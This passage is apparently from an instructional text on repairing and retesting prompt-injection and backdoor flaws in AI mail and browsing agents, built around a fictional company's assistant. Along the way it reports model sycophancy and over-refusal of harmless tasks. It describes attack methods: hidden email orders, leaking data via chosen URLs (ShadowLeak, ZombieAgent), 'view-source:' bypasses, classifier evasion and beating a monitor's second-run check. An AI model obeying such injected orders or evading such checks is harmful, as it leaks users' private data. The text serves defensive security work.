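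The backdoor should come first, because someone already seems to be using it. Until customers have changed versions, Dunmere should warn them not to pay an invoice based only on a summary. Requiring approval for outgoing mail is only a mitigation, because a customer in a hurry might still approve a malicious message. But it takes far less time than retraining and gives the engineers time to work out how to change the model's behaviour.

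## Repairing a model's behaviour

Requiring approval for outgoing mail gives Dunmere time to repair the assistant, which still obeyed the hidden order in 31 of 100 trials. The company must decide how to change that behaviour. Some repairs take hours and others take months, and most of the quick ones only make an attack less likely to succeed.

### New instructions and rollback

Changing the system prompt is the quickest fix because it requires no training. Dunmere could tell the assistant to ignore instructions it finds in emails. It could also repeat the customer's request after the untrusted text, or mark that text so the model can recognise it. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) note in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that such methods depend on what the model has learned and offer no guarantees.

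The next quickest repair is a rollback, a return to an earlier version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one in unusual detail. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. The flaw was not a security vulnerability, but the same repair would have worked for one. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that the model was misbehaving. They changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

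A rollback doesn't require a diagnosis. OpenAI finished this rollback before it fully understood the cause, which it later thought was a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. But a rollback also discards whatever was good in the update, and OpenAI had been trying to improve the model's use of memory and recent data.

Sometimes the fault is in the software that runs the model, not in the weights. For 56.5 hours in August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 gave worse answers to some requests, according to a notice from Anthropic quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. The cause was new software for running the model, so Anthropic restored the old software.

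Going back to Mail 1 remediates Dunmere's backdoor, because Mail 1 never learned it. Going back would not help with the mail leak, since Mail 1 reads strangers' emails in the same way. An older model may also lack later protections. In Google's tests, for example, Gemini 2.0 was much easier to hijack than Gemini 2.5.

### Input and output classifiers

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add a classifier, a separate program that checks requests or answers and blocks suspicious ones. This cannot make the model less capable, but it can block harmless requests or answers.

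In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) investigated how few examples of a new attack a developer needs to update a classifier. They took one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak, had a language model write 1,000 imitations of each kind, and trained the classifier on the imitations along with harmless prompts. The update cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds by 99.6%, averaged over three protected models.

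The team also tested altered versions of the attacks. One attack in the training examples wrote requests in a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, and its altered version used Morse code. Success rates on altered attacks fell by 93.6%, and refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly. A simpler defence, which blocked text matching certain patterns, also worked well on the original kinds of attack, but its effectiveness dropped more on the altered ones.

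These results show what a developer can do against people who reuse or modify a known attack. The researchers chose the modified attacks in advance, so nobody was trying to beat the updated classifier. They also assumed that the developer would soon notice a successful jailbreak.

Anthropic's later classifiers protect Claude models against requests for help with weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples it generates from written rules about what is allowed. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first version refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

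*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around that version, which checked requests and answers separately. An attacker could scatter the pieces of a forbidden question through a computer program and ask the model to reassemble them. An attacker could also have the model call chemicals "food flavorings", which looked harmless to a classifier that saw only the answer. Such tricks also make the model less accurate. Two attacks that combined them reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a science test from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. The large difference suggests that attackers could find other attacks that reduce accuracy less.

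Anthropic's solution was a classifier that reads the answer together with the request. This cost more to run, so the team added a cheap first check. In the latest design, that check is a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the protected model already produces as it writes. Only if the probe finds something suspicious, in about 5.5% of traffic, does a larger classifier examine the conversation. The team compared four designs:

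| Design | Relative computing cost | Share of real traffic refused | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and answer | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier for both | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

A jailbreak counts as serious here if it gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Some of the refused requests may be genuine attacks, so the share of traffic wrongly refused is at most the figure in the table.

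The cost clearly fell, but the gain in security is less certain. Even if the first and last designs were equally vulnerable, there would be about a 15% chance that at most one of the 14 jailbreaks would be found in the smaller test. Expert testers outside the main programme also found jailbreaks against the third design that worked across most questions, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

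A classifier only mitigates the problem, because the model behind it would still give the forbidden answer. It may also suit Dunmere's problem less well than Anthropic's. Weapons are a fairly narrow subject, whereas "please forward this to accounts" is a normal sentence in a business email. The classifier would have to work out whether it was meant for a person or for the assistant. Even if it wrongly blocked only 0.05% of messages, it would stop 500 in every million.

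### A learned prefix

Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, propose a repair that a vendor can send to customers as a small file. A language model converts each token of its input into a list of numbers before processing it. The patch is 50 extra lists, placed in front of every prompt. These "virtual tokens" don't have to correspond to real words, so training can give them any values. For Llama-2-7B, they add about 200,000 numbers, or 0.003% of the model's parameters. The original weights stay the same, and a customer can remove the patch at any time.

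To train the patch, the vendor needs a safer reference model but only has to see its answers, not its weights. In the first stage, supervised training adjusts the patch until the patched model tends to give the reference model's answers. The second stage is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt: a good one from the reference model and a bad one from the original. The training minimises

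−log σ(β × [log(p(good)/p₀(good)) − log(p(bad)/p₀(bad))]).

*p* is the probability that the patched model gives an answer, and *p*₀ is the original model's probability. σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β, which the team set to 0.1, controls the strength of the preference. The result gets smaller as the patched model becomes more likely than the original to give the good answer and less likely to give the bad one. For toxicity, the team kept only pairs in which the good answer was much less toxic than the bad one and acceptable in itself.

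Both stages were needed. Supervised training alone left the model almost as toxic as before, and preference training alone made its writing much less fluent.

The team trained separate patches for three problems. The toxicity test used prompts that tend to provoke offensive text, and a prompt failed if any of its 25 answers was toxic. The bias test measured how often models used gendered words to describe people whose gender the prompt had not specified. The third test used 320 harmful requests.

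| Measure | Model | Original | Patched | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with a toxic answer | Llama-2-7B | 99.2% | 12.5% | 46.7% |
| | Llama-3-8B | 98.3% | 45.8% | 35.8% |
| | Aya-23-8B | 96.7% | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| Sentences with gendered words | Llama-2-7B | 29% | 1% | 0% |
| | Vicuna-7B | 31% | 0% | 0% |
| | Vicuna-13B | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful requests answered | Gemma2-9B | 68% | 0% | 0% |
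| | Mistral-7B | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| | Llama-3-8B | 68% | 0% | 0% |

The patches reduced the share of harmful requests answered much more than a written instruction did. Adding a sentence that asked for safe responses lowered that share only to between 28% and 57%.

Some of these results are weaker than they look, however. The 12.5% figure for Llama-2-7B may not be typical, because in another of the team's experiments a toxicity patch for the same model left 43% of prompts with a toxic answer. The bias patch also removed gendered words more thoroughly than it removed the underlying gender preference. In Vicuna-13B, a measure of the gap between the probabilities of female and male words fell only from 0.45 to 0.43. In two of the published examples, the patched Vicuna-7B gave almost identical descriptions of a friend who likes grey and a friend who likes collecting, calling both sociable, eager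 to learn and fond of travel.

General knowledge hardly changed in the two Llama models after the toxicity patch, but Aya-23-8B's score on a broad test fell from 49.4% to 44.0%. The team reports no such test for the patch against harmful requests. This matters because a model that refused everything would also answer 0% of harmful requests.

Arif and colleagues tried three kinds of jailbreak on the third patch. One used a language model to revise each attack up to five times, another added strings of tokens in a simplified version of a known method, and the last used ready-made templates. All three always worked on the unpatched models and never on the patched ones. But none was designed to defeat the prefix, so the method has not been tested against attackers who know about the patch and plan around it. The team leaves these stronger attacks as an open question.

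The patch's best feature is that it uses few resources. Training it took about 1.7 hours of graphics processor time, compared with roughly 96 for the safer reference model. The patch is a 4.71-megabyte file, while the full model is 13 gigabytes, and it slows the model by 2.5%.

Combining patches works less well for models than for software, where administrators routinely install one patch after another. When the team trained a single prefix as a patch for toxicity, then bias, then harmful requests, the share of prompts with a toxic answer rose from 43% to 85%. Keeping the earlier patches fixed and adding new ones raised the share to 93%. Averaging three separate patches was worse still, as toxicity returned almost completely and the model refused fewer harmful requests than it had with no patch.

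A prefix is a mitigation, since the original behaviour remains in the weights and returns when someone removes it. Dunmere could easily send a prefix to the customers who run their own copies, but Arif and colleagues did not test prefixes against prompt injection.

### Fine-tuning and adversarial training

Developers can also change the model's weights through fine-tuning. For security, they often use adversarial training. *PIPETTE* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which an automated red team finds attacks that work and the developer trains the model to ignore them and finish the user's task.

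Google prepared Gemini 2.5 this way. Shi and colleagues inserted strong attacks into realistic conversations and paired them with responses that showed the desired behaviour. They kept these responses close to what the model would normally write, to reduce the risk of making it worse at other things.

DPO is also a common choice for this training, but *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) identifies a problem with it. DPO compares the new model with the original on the same prompt. If the prompt contains an injection, the original model is likely to obey it, so the comparison keeps the new model close to the behaviour it is supposed to lose. Chen and colleagues instead calculate *p*₀ from the prompt without the injection, which they can do because they inserted the injection themselves. The new model then learns to respond as if the injection were not there.

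They also trained on much stronger attacks than earlier teams had, keeping the best of 240 attempts for each example. At least one of 800 attack attempts succeeded against the resulting 27-billion-parameter model on 8.8% of tasks, compared with 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign, which they describe as the best-defended earlier model. The new model did about as well as its undefended version on nine tests of ordinary ability.

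This method requires the application to mark untrusted text for the model. Dunmere can do that because it can identify which text came from an email. The method does not cover cases where the user wants the model to follow instructions in a document.

Training has been less successful for agents that browse the web. In *AdvSim2Real* (2026), an agent completed 74.9% of its tasks without attacks, but only 23.0% when another model could insert one injection per task. Three rounds of adversarial training raised the completion rate under attack to 30.7%, with almost all of the gain coming from the first round. The attacker in this test was not used in training, so this small gain carried over to a new attacker.

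Fine-tuning can also have side effects that ordinary tests miss. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with users gave good results. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for excessive agreement and released the update anyway. Security training could also make a model too suspicious. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in MultiAgentDojo, their set of tests for prompt injection in groups of agents. They suspect the model associated the test environment with attacks, so it might refuse less often in normal use.

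Companies often combine training with other repairs. When OpenAI's automated attacker finds a new class of attack on the Atlas browser, the company trains the browser's agent to resist it and uses records of the attack to improve monitoring and safety instructions, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks*. Still, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

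Adversarial training counts as a mitigation because it only makes the model less likely to confuse orders with ordinary content. If Dunmere reduced the attack's success rate from 31% to 1%, an attacker who emailed 1,000 customers could still expect to steal mail from about ten of them.

### Keeping untrusted text away from actions

Dunmere could instead change the product so that the model's mistakes matter less. The simplest way is to block the assistant from using the mail-sending function when a customer asks for a summary. A hidden instruction could still affect the summary, but the assistant could not forward anything.

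This doesn't work for requests that involve both reading and sending. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, is designed for those. It builds on an earlier proposal by Willison to divide the work between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A "privileged" model sees the user's request but no untrusted text. It writes a short program that sets out which tools to use and in what order.
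2. An interpreter runs the program and fetches the emails or documents it needs.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts the information that the program asks for.
4. The interpreter labels each piece of information with its source and the people who may read it.
5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks these labels against the developer's security policies and allows or blocks the action.

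Suppose a customer asks Dunmere's assistant to send a contract to the address in Bob's latest email. The privileged model writes a program that finds the email, extracts the address and sends the contract. An instruction hidden in the email to forward the week's mail has no effect on the program, because the privileged model never receives it. The attacker could still make the quarantined model return the wrong address. The labels would show that the address came from an email, and a policy could stop the assistant from sending a contract there.

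CaMeL's main drawback is that the privileged model has to plan before it has seen the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it with five models on industrial maintenance tasks shared among several agents. CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Many tasks failed because the need for another step became clear only after a tool had returned its results. The team used no security policies in these tests, and adding them could block more legitimate actions.

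The protection can also fail when agents work together. If a protected agent copies text from an email into its instructions to another protected agent, the second agent treats the text as a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues used this weakness to make a group of agents email job applicants' details to an outsider. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. In a test with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. The extension lowered usefulness on the maintenance tasks by another 3.2 points. Multi-CaMeL's guarantee depends on the interpreter labelling everything correctly, and the current interpreter can miss some indirect influences of untrusted data.

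CaMeL checks its policies only when the program reaches each action, so it may do a lot of work before reaching a forbidden step. Another successor, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. Dunmere could use it to require that every plan ask the customer before sending mail. If a plan breaks a rule, the checker produces an example of the violation, which the privileged model can use to rewrite the plan. The check handles loops conservatively, so it may reject some safe plans.

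*CapLite* (2026) is meant for small models and doesn't require them to write a program. One component checks where the values in each action came from. Without this check, the models completed 5.6 percentage points more tasks, but 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded. The full system completed only about a quarter of ordinary tasks, so it may be of little use to Dunmere's customers.

Separation is also harder for agents that use a computer's command line. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL and another control system, Progent, to such agents and found no clear reduction in successful attacks. Progent also reduced usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. These results apply only to the adaptations tested, but they suggest that a design may not keep its guarantees in a new setting. A single command-line tool can read, change and send almost anything, which probably makes useful policies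 hard to write.

### Choosing a repair for the mail leak

Each of these repairs would affect Dunmere's mail leak differently:

| Repair | Effect on the leak | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Return to Mail 1 | None | Neither |
| Classifier for incoming mail | Blocks some hidden orders | Mitigation |
| Learned prefix | Might make obedience less likely | Mitigation |
| Adversarial training | Makes obedience less likely | Mitigation |
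| No sending during summaries | Prevents the reported attack | Remediation |
| Separate planning and reading | Stops emails from adding actions to the plan | Remediation, if the separation has no gaps |

Dunmere should start by removing the send function from summary requests. This is a small change to ordinary code that takes very little away from customers, and it works even if the model follows every hidden instruction it reads. The company can add a classifier soon afterwards and use the emails the classifier blocks as examples for adversarial training.

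Replies need more work. Dunmere could let the assistant send mail only to addresses that the customer has typed or chosen, and build a CaMeL-style separation for more complicated requests. Some requests will not fit that separation. If a customer tells the assistant to do whatever Anna's email asks, Anna's text has to determine the action, so no design can treat it purely as data. For those requests, the assistant should show the customer exactly what it will send, and to whom, before sending it.

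## Testing whether a fix to a model's behaviour holds

Blocking the send function protects customers when they ask for a summary, but they also want the assistant to write and send replies. For that, Dunmere needs a model that is less likely to obey orders that strangers hide in emails. Suppose the company trains Mail 1, the last version without the backdoor, to ignore such orders and calls the result Mail 3. It then has to test whether the training worked.

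A code patch is easier to check than a fix to a model's behaviour. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) replays each exploit ten times, because some bugs depend on timing, then runs the program's own tests and the test that its developers wrote for the fix. Dunmere would learn very little from ten replays, because if Mail 3 still obeyed the hidden order in 1% of attempts, it would have about a 90% chance of passing all ten.

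### The steps of a test

1. Reproduce the fault on the old version. The earlier figure of 31 successes in 100 came from Mail 2, so Dunmere needs a new one for Mail 1.
2. Replay the same attack on the new version, with the same tools and settings.
3. Try variants, such as paraphrases, other languages, other positions in the inbox and other harmful goals. Some kinds of attack should be ones that the training never included.
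4. Let an attacker who knows how the fix works look for new attacks.
5. Rerun the usefulness tests on both versions.
6. Keep the cases as regression tests for later versions.

For the first four steps, Dunmere should switch off its other protections and use a dummy mail function that records what the model tries to send. Otherwise the approval prompt could hide a failure of the training. The company should then repeat the attacks with everything switched on, because customers use the product that way.

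*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a similar routine for Gemini in Gmail and Docs. Google staff reproduce each new attack, generate variants of it and keep some of them out of training to use for validation. They then simulate attacks on the products with and without the defence they are testing. Gavish explains the method but gives no success rates, so outsiders cannot judge the results.

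Dunmere's results might look like this:

| Test | Mail 1 | Mail 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original email | 84 of 300 succeed | 0 of 300 |
| Rewordings of attacks used in training | 90 of 300 | 2 of 300 |
| Kinds of attack kept out of training | 72 of 300 | 11 of 300 |
| Searches by an attacker who knows the fix | 10 of 10 find a working attack | 4 of 10 |
| Ordinary tasks | 183 of 200 completed | 179 of 200 |

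A team that stopped testing after the replay would have closed the vulnerability record. The training clearly helped, but less against unfamiliar attacks, and a determined attacker still has a good chance of finding one that works.

The usefulness result is inconclusive. With 200 tasks, each completion rate has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so Mail 3 could be slightly worse than Mail 1 or no worse. The tasks should include harmless emails that contain instructions for people, to check that the training has not made Mail 3 treat such emails as attacks.

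### What a clean result proves

Mail 3 resisted the original email 300 times out of 300. To see what that proves, suppose that the attack really succeeds with probability *p*, independently in each trial. The chance of seeing no success in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces much of its modern use to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who warned doctors that seeing no complications does not make the risk zero. For Mail 3, the bound is about 1%. If the true rate were 0.1%, a test of 300 trials would still show no failures 74% of the time.

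Even a low rate matters if an attacker can keep trying:

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates the exact numbers for the first three rows as 299, 2,995 and 29,956. At ten seconds a trial, 30,000 trials would take one machine about three and a half days. Dunmere could run that many for one email, but not for every variant it can think of. The bounds also hold only if the judge misses no successes.

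If one of the 300 trials had succeeded, the upper bound would have risen to about 1.6%. Small improvements take even more trials to confirm. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 trials of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 1% to 0.5%.

Some failures are too rare for ordinary tests to catch. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) considers harmful outputs that occur once in a million attempts, which a tester who generates ten answers per prompt will almost never see. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) finds that models' failures follow patterns, so a tester can sample more heavily where failures are likely and correct for this when calculating the failure rate. But it tested three small models on school mathematics, where nobody was trying to cause a failure.

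### Related attacks and unseen attacks

The formula assumes independent trials. Repeating the same email with a fresh copy of the inbox each time nearly meets that assumption, but the resulting bound applies only to that email in that inbox. To learn about a wider range of attacks, Dunmere has to vary them, and the variants are usually related and so not independent.

Suppose its 300 rewordings come from 12 basic attacks, each written in 25 ways. If Mail 3 resists one version of an attack, it will probably resist most of the others, so the last 24 add less information than the first. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the number of trials by

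1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of trials in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With *m* = 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 300 trials are worth about 88. Even if all 300 had failed, the upper bound would be about 3.4%, not 1%. Kaur treats the correction as an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the groups where the correlation is substantial.

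Published results can be hard to interpret for the same reason. Kaur cites Anthropic's report that Claude 2, an early model, gave an answer more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 test prompts. Anthropic generated five answers to each prompt, and for one of the four prompts about half the answers were bad. Because Anthropic counted prompts rather than answers, readers can't calculate how often a user would receive a harmful answer.

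The messages in a thorough search for an attack are even less independent of each other. An expert might send 100 messages, basing each on the reply to the last. Kaur therefore counts the whole search as one trial, and a second trial must start again with a different person or random seed and no shared notes. Dunmere's fourth test has a sample size of ten, however many emails the attackers wrote, and its result of 4 in 10 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 74%.

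However many trials a test runs, it can't bound the success rate of a kind of attack it leaves out. If Mail 3 obeyed every hidden order written in Welsh, and the test included no Welsh emails, it could pass 30,000 trials and still fail every time an attacker wrote in Welsh. The bound applies to real attacks only if they resemble the tested ones, and attackers have good reason to use attacks that don't.

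### What a failed search is worth

A failed search is evidence of a good fix only if the same search would probably have succeeded against a bad one. Kaur gives the example of a search that breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe drop by a factor of nine. If the search still breaks 90% of unsafe models but also breaks 85% of safe ones, failure reduces the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

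This is why Dunmere also ran its searches on Mail 1, where ten successes showed that the attackers were competent. By contrast, *RAISED* (2026), which trains agents to resist prompt injection, tested its defended model with an automated attacker that could not improve its attempts because it received no signal about which were better. The paper does not present the attacker's failure as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks.

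### Attackers who adapt to the fix

Many published defences have passed only tests with fixed attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against attackers who could adapt to them. For each defence, they chose an attack method likely to work, such as an automated search or a model trained by reinforcement learning to attack. They checked the successful attacks by hand because automated attackers sometimes scored well without achieving the goal.

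| How the defence works | Defences | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 96% |
| A separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A check that the attacker is not supposed to know about | MELON | 95% |
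| | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. Static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign. The success rates for adaptive attacks come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

Attackers who know how a fix works can get around it more often, as MELON's result shows. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction probably came from the untrusted text. Attackers who knew nothing about this check succeeded 76% of the time, while those who knew how it worked succeeded 95% of the time by writing attacks that behaved differently in the second run. Dunmere should therefore explain its fix to its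 testers. It could not keep the fix secret for long, because customers who run their own copies can study the model for as long as they like.

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with over 500 participants, who together beat all 40 challenges. On a selection of scenarios that both the participants and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the participants together in 100%. The human figure combines the efforts of hundreds of people, so it is hard to compare with one program's, but a real product may also face hundreds of attackers.

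Tests in 2026 again found that adaptive attacks succeeded more often than fixed ones, though the gap was not always as large. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the strongest fixed attack with the strongest adaptive attack on each of several defences. On one small model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. *AutoDojo* (2026) gives a reason to test the model without the defence as well. Its fixed attacks succeeded only 0.3% of the time on an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5, so a defence that did nothing would have seemed highly effective.

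The strength of the attacker matters as much as its freedom to adapt. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, November 2026) describes a Google DeepMind attacker made up of 16 AI agents. The agents work in teams of two, share notes and can see the best attacks found so far. In each of the 100 test scenarios, the target model has an ordinary task, and the attack has to make it use an unrelated tool with exactly the right details. The action is usually harmless in itself, so the test separates a model's ability to ignore a stranger's orders from its ability to recognise a dangerous request.

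The team used different models as the attacker and switched off the protections outside the target model. The share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded within 150 tries was:

| Attacking model | Against Gemini 3.6 Flash | Against Gemini 3.8 Flash | Against Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89% | 27% | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97% | 66% | 13% |

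Someone who had only the two weaker attackers would have seen Gemini 4 Argon resist in all 100 scenarios, and might have put the upper bound at 3%. A stronger attacker succeeded in 13% with the same number of tries, and in 34% when it could use its full allowance of 320. Both weaker attackers had also easily beaten Gemini 3.6 Flash, so success against an old version shows that an attacker is competent, but not that it is strong enough to test the new one. (A separate analysis in the paper puts one of the two zeros at 0.9%.)

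Recent Gemini models had scored below 1% when tested with attacks from the human competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran. That score came from replaying attacks written for other models, so Kurakin and colleagues' results do not contradict it. Attack success also depends on access to information. Gemini 3.8 Flash's success rate against Gemini 4 Argon rose from 0% to 8% when it could read Argon's private reasoning.

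Automated attackers are also worse at finding some kinds of attack than others. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that involve images or unfold over several messages. If it finds no attacks of these kinds, that is weaker evidence that a fix holds against them.

### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

In 2025, OpenAI fixed a leak in ChatGPT that closely resembled Dunmere's. A user had to connect ChatGPT to a Gmail account and ask about the inbox. A stranger's email in that inbox contained hidden instructions for the agent to collect personal details and open a web address with those details added to the end. The website's owner could then read them in its logs.

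The security company Radware discovered the attack. Its *ShadowLeak* (2025) reports that the attack worked about half the time at first and considerably more often after the researchers reworded it. OpenAI's servers made the request, so an employer monitoring its own network would not have seen it. According to ThaiCERT's *"ShadowLeak" Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025), Radware reported the vulnerability on 18 June and OpenAI patched it in early August.

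OpenAI blocked the original attack by letting ChatGPT open web addresses only exactly as it had received them. On 26 September, eight days after publishing ShadowLeak, Radware reported a way round the fix. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes an email that supplies ready-made addresses, one for each letter and digit. The agent spelled out the private data by opening the matching addresses in order, without changing any of them.

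A reviewer at Bugcrowd, which handles OpenAI's bounty reports, reproduced the attack within days. OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, 81 days after the report, and Radware (2026) announced it publicly on 8 January.

To test the fix against the whole class of vulnerability, a tester would have had to check whether an outsider could learn anything about the private data from the agent's requests. A tester who checked only whether ChatGPT could still add data to an address would have found that it could not, and marked the vulnerability as fixed. But an agent can also reveal data through its choice of which address to request. If it chooses freely among 37 addresses, it can reveal about 5.2 bits with each request (log₂ 37), and even two addresses are enough to reveal one bit at a time.

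Dunmere could test this with a guessing game. In each trial, a program randomly picks one of two invented secrets and puts it in the inbox, and the assistant processes a malicious email. A second tester sees only the requests that leave the system and guesses which secret was there. If the tester is right in 59 or more of 100 trials, which would happen by chance less than 5% of the time, the assistant is probably leaking. The tester can use the choice, order, number and timing of the requests as clues, so they don't need to know the leak's route in advance, but somebody still has to write an email that exploits it.

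Radware found a second gap of the same kind. OpenAI's rules stopped ChatGPT from using its long-term memory in a conversation once it had used a connected service such as Gmail, but it could still read its memory first and then use the service. Malicious instructions stored in memory could therefore continue the attack in later conversations. Testing the two functions in both orders would have exposed this gap.

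OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (28 January 2026) describes a broader protection. An agent may automatically open an address only if an independent web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address in public. Otherwise, the agent has to find an alternative or the user sees a warning. According to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, the same mechanism covers browsing in Atlas and searches in Deep Research, so a fix in one place protects several products.

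This is a much better rule, because an address that contains one user's data will almost never be public already. OpenAI says the rule is meant to prevent quiet leaks through the address itself, and does not promise that the page is trustworthy or free of malicious instructions. But the rule is applied to each address separately, and a choice among several public addresses can still reveal information. OpenAI's post does not discuss that possibility or mention ZombieAgent, so a tester should check for such leaks.

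### A patch that failed its first retest

Perplexity's Comet browser had a similar problem in 2026, but the security researchers who found it, at Zenity Labs, tested the patch before publishing. They had found that a calendar invitation could make Comet's agent open private files on the user's computer and send their contents to a website. According to Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*, which gives the full timeline, Zenity reported the attack on 22 October 2025 and Perplexity issued a fix on 23 January 2026.

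The fix was a rule in the browser's code, rather than an instruction to the model, that stopped the agent from opening addresses beginning with "file://", which refer to files on the user's machine. Four days later, Zenity confirmed that the original attack no longer worked but found that the agent could reach the same files by putting "view-source:" in front of the address. Perplexity issued a second patch on 11 February, and Zenity confirmed it two days later.

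The rule worked as written, but it covered only one way of naming a file. A better test would have put a file containing an invented password on the computer and checked whether the agent could obtain the password by any means. Zenity does not list the other routes it tried before accepting the second patch, so its confirmation is good evidence that the two known routes are closed but weaker evidence about any others. Zenity extended its disclosure deadline from 90 to 120 days to allow for the second patch, which suggests that vendors should leave time for a failed first attempt.

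Saying that a flaw is "fixed" is less useful without details of the retest. LayerX, another security company, persuaded six AI browsing tools to give away login details by presenting the theft as part of a game. Its published table lists OpenAI's browser as "fixed" and Anthropic's Chrome plugin as "patch failed", but gives no details of either retest. Readers therefore can't tell whether OpenAI's fix stops every game of this kind or only the one LayerX used.

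### When a guarantee can replace sampling

Dunmere doesn't need 30,000 trials to check that the assistant can't send mail during a summary, because ordinary code enforces that rule. The developers can temporarily replace the model with a short program that tries every forbidden action. If the code blocks them all, it will also block them when a real model attempts them, even if an attacker has manipulated the model. One trial per action is usually enough, as it was for the loader.

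This works only if every route to the action passes through the check. Dunmere has to list those routes: sending, forwarding, replying, issuing calendar invitations and anything else that contacts the outside world. Image loading is easy to miss. If the summary window automatically loads images from addresses the model supplies, the model can leak data without using the mail function. Radware demonstrated a weaker version of its attack that used images in this way.

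*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) supports putting checks in code. Its adaptive attacker made over 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine differently defended systems. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only a filter in the application's code held. It checked each answer before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The attacks were related to one another, so the rule of three would overstate the evidence. Dunmere would also find the filter hard to copy, because a program can look for a known password but can't easily recognise everything private in a customer's mail.

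A design guarantee covers only the property the code enforces. Blocking the send function does not keep summaries accurate, and the guarantee no longer holds if a developer later adds another way to send data. Restricting replies to addresses the customer has typed or chosen would guarantee who receives them but not what they contain, so Mail 3's resistance to hidden orders would still matter.

A formal certificate goes further by proving a property of the model itself. For an image classifier, it might prove that changing ten or fewer pixels cannot alter the answer. That certificate would not cover the T-shirt pattern described earlier, which changes far more of the picture.

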